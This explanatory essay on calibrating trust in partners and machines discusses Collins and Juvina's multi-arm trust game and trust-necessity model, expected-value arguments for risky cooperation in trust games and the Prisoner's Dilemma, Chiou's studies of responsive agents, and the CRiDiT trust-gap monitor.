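Collins and Juvina tested this idea with a game that combines the trust game with the multi-arm bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler tries several slot machines to find the best one. In each of 120 rounds, a participant receives 40 points and divides them between three partners and themselves. The experimenters multiply whatever a partner accepts by four, and the partner can then return some of it. A partner may also be unavailable for a round, in which case the participant gets back any points sent to that partner.

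The partners were programs, and all three were equally generous. In the first 70 rounds, they returned 75% of what they received, or three points for every point sent. After that, they returned 25% on average, so participants did no better by investing than by keeping their points. The partners differed only in availability. One was available in every round, another in about one round in three, and the last in about one in six. The experimenters told half the participants that the partners were people and the other half that they were computer algorithms.

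Collins and Juvina measured trust by the points participants sent to each partner. They predicted that participants would trust the less available partners less, although all three were equally trustworthy. They also predicted that when returns fell, participants would trust all three partners less overall but briefly try to build trust where they had little.

### Trust necessity

These predictions came from a computer model of how people learn to trust. Juvina, Lebiere and Gonzalez (2015) built the original version in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Strategic Interaction* to explain how experience in the Prisoner's Dilemma affects play in Chicken, and vice versa. The model keeps two running scores for each partner. The first, trust, reflects how well the partner has behaved. The second, trust necessity, reflects how much the player needs to establish trust that is missing.

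In the Prisoner's Dilemma, trust necessity rises when both players defect and falls when the player cooperates but the partner defects. A long run of mutual defection therefore lowers trust and raises trust necessity, until the model starts to cooperate despite having no evidence that the partner will cooperate too. If the partner keeps defecting, trust necessity falls again and the model stops cooperating.

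In the multi-arm trust game, the two scores determine what the model learns from each investment:

| Trust | Trust necessity | Effect of investing in the partner |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | Any level | Reward based on what both players earn |
| **Low** | High | Reward based on what the partner earns |
| **Low** | Low | Penalty |

Before investing, the model predicts each partner's return from its memory of similar rounds. It then raises or lowers its previous investment, depending on this prediction and on which change has brought more reward in the past.

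Juvina, Collins and colleagues (2019) had already extended the model in *Toward a Unified Theory of Learned Trust in Interpersonal and Human-Machine Interactions* so that trust decays without new evidence, even if the partner has never misbehaved. The model's trust level is therefore lower for a partner that is often unavailable.

### What participants did

Collins and Juvina recruited 44 people online and excluded 11 whose choices looked erratic. In the first 70 rounds, the rest invested more and more in the partner that was always available and less in the other two. When returns fell, they sharply cut their investments in that partner and briefly raised them in the others. It made almost no difference whether they thought the partners were people or computers.

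Collins and Juvina interpret the low early investments as under-trust and the brief increase as over-trust. But a participant with accurate beliefs would have had reason to do both. If a partner returns three points for one when it is available, and the participant gets the points back when it isn't, each point brings in the following on average:

| Use of the point | First 70 rounds | Last 50 rounds |
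|---|---|---|
| **Partner available every round** | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| **Partner available one round in three** | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| **Partner available one round in six** | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| **Keeping it** | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Even participants who knew that the partners were equally generous would have earned most in the first 70 rounds by sending all 40 points to the one that was always available, so low investments in the others don't show low trust. In a questionnaire after the game, participants reported more trust in the always-available partner (3.6, versus 2.9 and 2.8 for the others). However, the experimenters had told them that partners could choose whether to interact, so they had some reason to consider the others less dependable.

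The brief increase has a similar explanation. When the first partner stopped returning points, participants had seen little or no evidence that the others had changed too. Judging by their records, the partner available one round in three was now the best investment. Participants moved their points within about three rounds, too soon to have learned much from the rarely available partners. Collins and Juvina take this as support for trust necessity. But people whose trust had high functional specificity, in Lee and See's sense, would also have moved quickly, because they would have lowered their expectations only of the first partner.

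The increase was also too small and brief for the main statistical analysis to detect. Because the partners never became more generous in response, the experiment could not show that trying to rebuild trust is beneficial.

The model describes the last 50 rounds better with trust necessity than without it. Its investments correlated with the participants' at 0.83 in the full model, 0.61 without trust necessity and 0.41 without either score. This is modest support, because Collins and Juvina adjusted the model's settings to fit the same data.

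### Why a risky round can pay

A simple calculation is a stronger argument for trusting a partner who may not cooperate than the experiment is. In the trust game of Karpus and colleagues, the first player gets 30 points by stopping, or 70 by passing if the second player cooperates and nothing otherwise. Suppose half of all AI second players cooperate 75% of the time and the other half 5%, and a person can't tell which kind they have. The chance of cooperation is then 40%, so passing earns 28 points on average, less than the 30 from stopping, and in a single game the person should stop.

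A person who plays ten rounds with the same AI and stops every time earns 300 points and learns nothing about the AI. Passing in the first round earns two points less on average than stopping, but it shows how the AI is likely to behave. If the AI cooperates, it is probably a cooperative one and the person should keep passing; otherwise they should stop. This plan earns about 368 points on average.

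Taking a risk can also change what the partner does. Suppose two players are stuck in mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, earning 30 points each per round, with ten rounds left. The person thinks there is a 20% chance that the partner copies their last move and an 80% chance that it always defects. If both sides match the other's record, neither will ever cooperate. To find out whether the partner is a copier, the person has to cooperate twice in a row. If it is, the person earns nothing in the first round and 70 points in each of the other nine, for a total of 630 instead of 300. If the partner still defects in the second round, the person can go back to defecting, having lost 60 points.

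The attempt gains 18 points on average and is worth making when the chance of a copier is above about 15%. With five rounds left, the chance would have to be above about 32%, because there is less time to benefit.

Trusting too little at first may also pay off. *When trust backfires* reports that in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, players who started with low trust were more likely to keep cooperating after early defections than those who started with high trust. Early defections often happen because players are being cautious, so low expectations may help a relationship survive a hesitant start. But if new partners often hold back, a person who expects this is predicting accurately rather than trusting too little.

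Letting trust fade over time can also pay off. A partner may have changed since the person last dealt with it, so old evidence should count for less. Collins and Juvina add that someone who keeps trusting a partner because of old evidence may miss chances to develop trust with others.

### Responsiveness as well as reliability

Chiou and John Lee argue that designers should make automation responsive to support a continuing process of trusting, rather than aim for maximum trust or even calibrated trust. They also argue that research should consider how people influence automation as well as how automation influences people. If a teammate's willingness to help depends on how the person treats it, a reliability figure is of little use in predicting what it will do.

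This argument builds on Chiou's earlier experiments. In one, described in *Cooperation in Human-Agent Systems to Support Resilience*, 36 people worked with an artificial agent on a simulated hospital scheduling task. The person and the agent could request resources from each other and grant or refuse those requests. People shared more with a cooperative agent than with an uncooperative one, and the pair worked together more effectively. In a second experiment, another 36 people faced a rush in their own hospital at the start. They tended not to ask for help, but they still granted the agent's requests according to how cooperative it was.

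Chiou (2016), in *Human-Agent Cooperation to Support Resilience*, then tested a version in which each side could give staff without first negotiating. Staff moved more freely and joint scores were higher than in the version with requests, although the two versions were tested in separate experiments. People gave staff to the cooperative agent sooner than to the uncooperative one. But participants who returned more of the uncooperative agent's help did not achieve better joint results; generosity can improve a partner's behaviour only if the partner can respond to it.

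The results show that an agent's cooperativeness affects the team's outcomes, which a study of reliability alone would miss. They do not show that people's expectations were poorly calibrated, because someone who accurately predicted how much each agent would help might have behaved the same way.

Chiou and Jessica Lee are trying to develop a way to measure responsiveness. Their draft criteria include whether a machine warns its partner early enough that it lacks the resources for a task, notices when the person has missed a signal, and makes clear who is doing what. They doubt that giving people more information to calibrate their trust will be enough. In complex work, people often have to decide without important facts, and too much information may tire them so much that they hand over both the task and their sense of responsibility for it. When they published the criteria, they had not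 yet tested the planned rating scale with participants.

People still need accurate expectations of a responsive machine, because its responses are one more thing they have to predict. If a navigation assistant usually warns its user about a missed signal, a user who relies on these warnings needs to know how often the assistant fails to give one.

### Accurate beliefs and risky choices

The attempt to restart cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't require a mistaken belief. The person knows that the partner will defect in the first round and thinks it has a 20% chance of cooperating in the second, and both forecasts can be perfectly calibrated. The person cooperates despite expecting defection because of what they might gain later. Similarly, trust necessity in Juvina's model changes the reward for investing but not the predicted return.

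Much of the conflict with calibration therefore disappears when researchers measure beliefs and choices separately, but many don't. According to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023), about 40% of the papers it covered compared a system's capabilities with users' beliefs, about 26% used only behaviour, and about 20% combined the two.

The distinction also matters for software that monitors trust. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed that repeatedly subtracts an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness, $M_t$, from an estimate of the person's trust, $H_t$:

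$$\Delta_t = H_t - M_t$$

If the gap exceeds a chosen threshold in either direction, the system displays a warning and prompts the language model to help correct the gap. A monitor that estimated trust only from choices could warn people against cooperating in a round when doing so might restart cooperation.

Accurate beliefs also help a person decide when to stop cooperating. In the example, a partner that still defects in the second round must always defect. Someone who then updates their belief loses 60 points, while someone who keeps hoping and cooperates for all ten rounds loses 300. Defenders of calibration can therefore accept temporary risks, as long as people update their beliefs on the evidence those risks produce.

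Overestimating a partner might help a person who is too cautious. Suppose someone will try to restart cooperation only if they think it has at least a 50% chance of working. If they mistake a 20% chance for a 50% one, they will make the attempt and gain 18 points on average. But if the real chance is only 5%, they will lose about 40 points on average. Explaining the long-term benefits to them would be safer than encouraging them to overestimate their partners.

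A partner's cooperation may depend on the person's own, and measuring beliefs separately does not solve this problem. Two people whose partner copies their moves can both predict it perfectly, even if one always defects and earns 30 points a round while the other always cooperates and earns 70. Their prediction errors are the same, so calibration alone can't show that the first person could earn more by cooperating. Researchers would also have to ask each person what the partner would do if that person behaved differently.

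Collins and Juvina note that people with high cognitive ability tend to trust others more. If partners' trustworthiness were fixed, greater ability should make people's trust more accurate, not higher. Collins and Juvina suggest that these people are better at building mutual trust, which makes their partners more trustworthy.

The other remaining disagreement is about decisions with no agreed right answer. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* imagines a hiker who asks an AI which of two paths is shorter as a storm approaches. The AI answers correctly, but the shorter path has no shelter, and the hiker slips in the rain and injures their head. The hiker was right to trust the AI about distance, but might have done better to wait or turn back. The paper argues that calibration suits problems whose options and possible outcomes are known in advance, and that researchers have applied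 it too widely. Economic games are such problems, but an AI teammate may also have to help decide what the team should aim for. The paper proposes judging how well people structure a decision and choose a strategy instead, but concedes that few would call the hiker's choice a success even if the reasoning behind it was sound.
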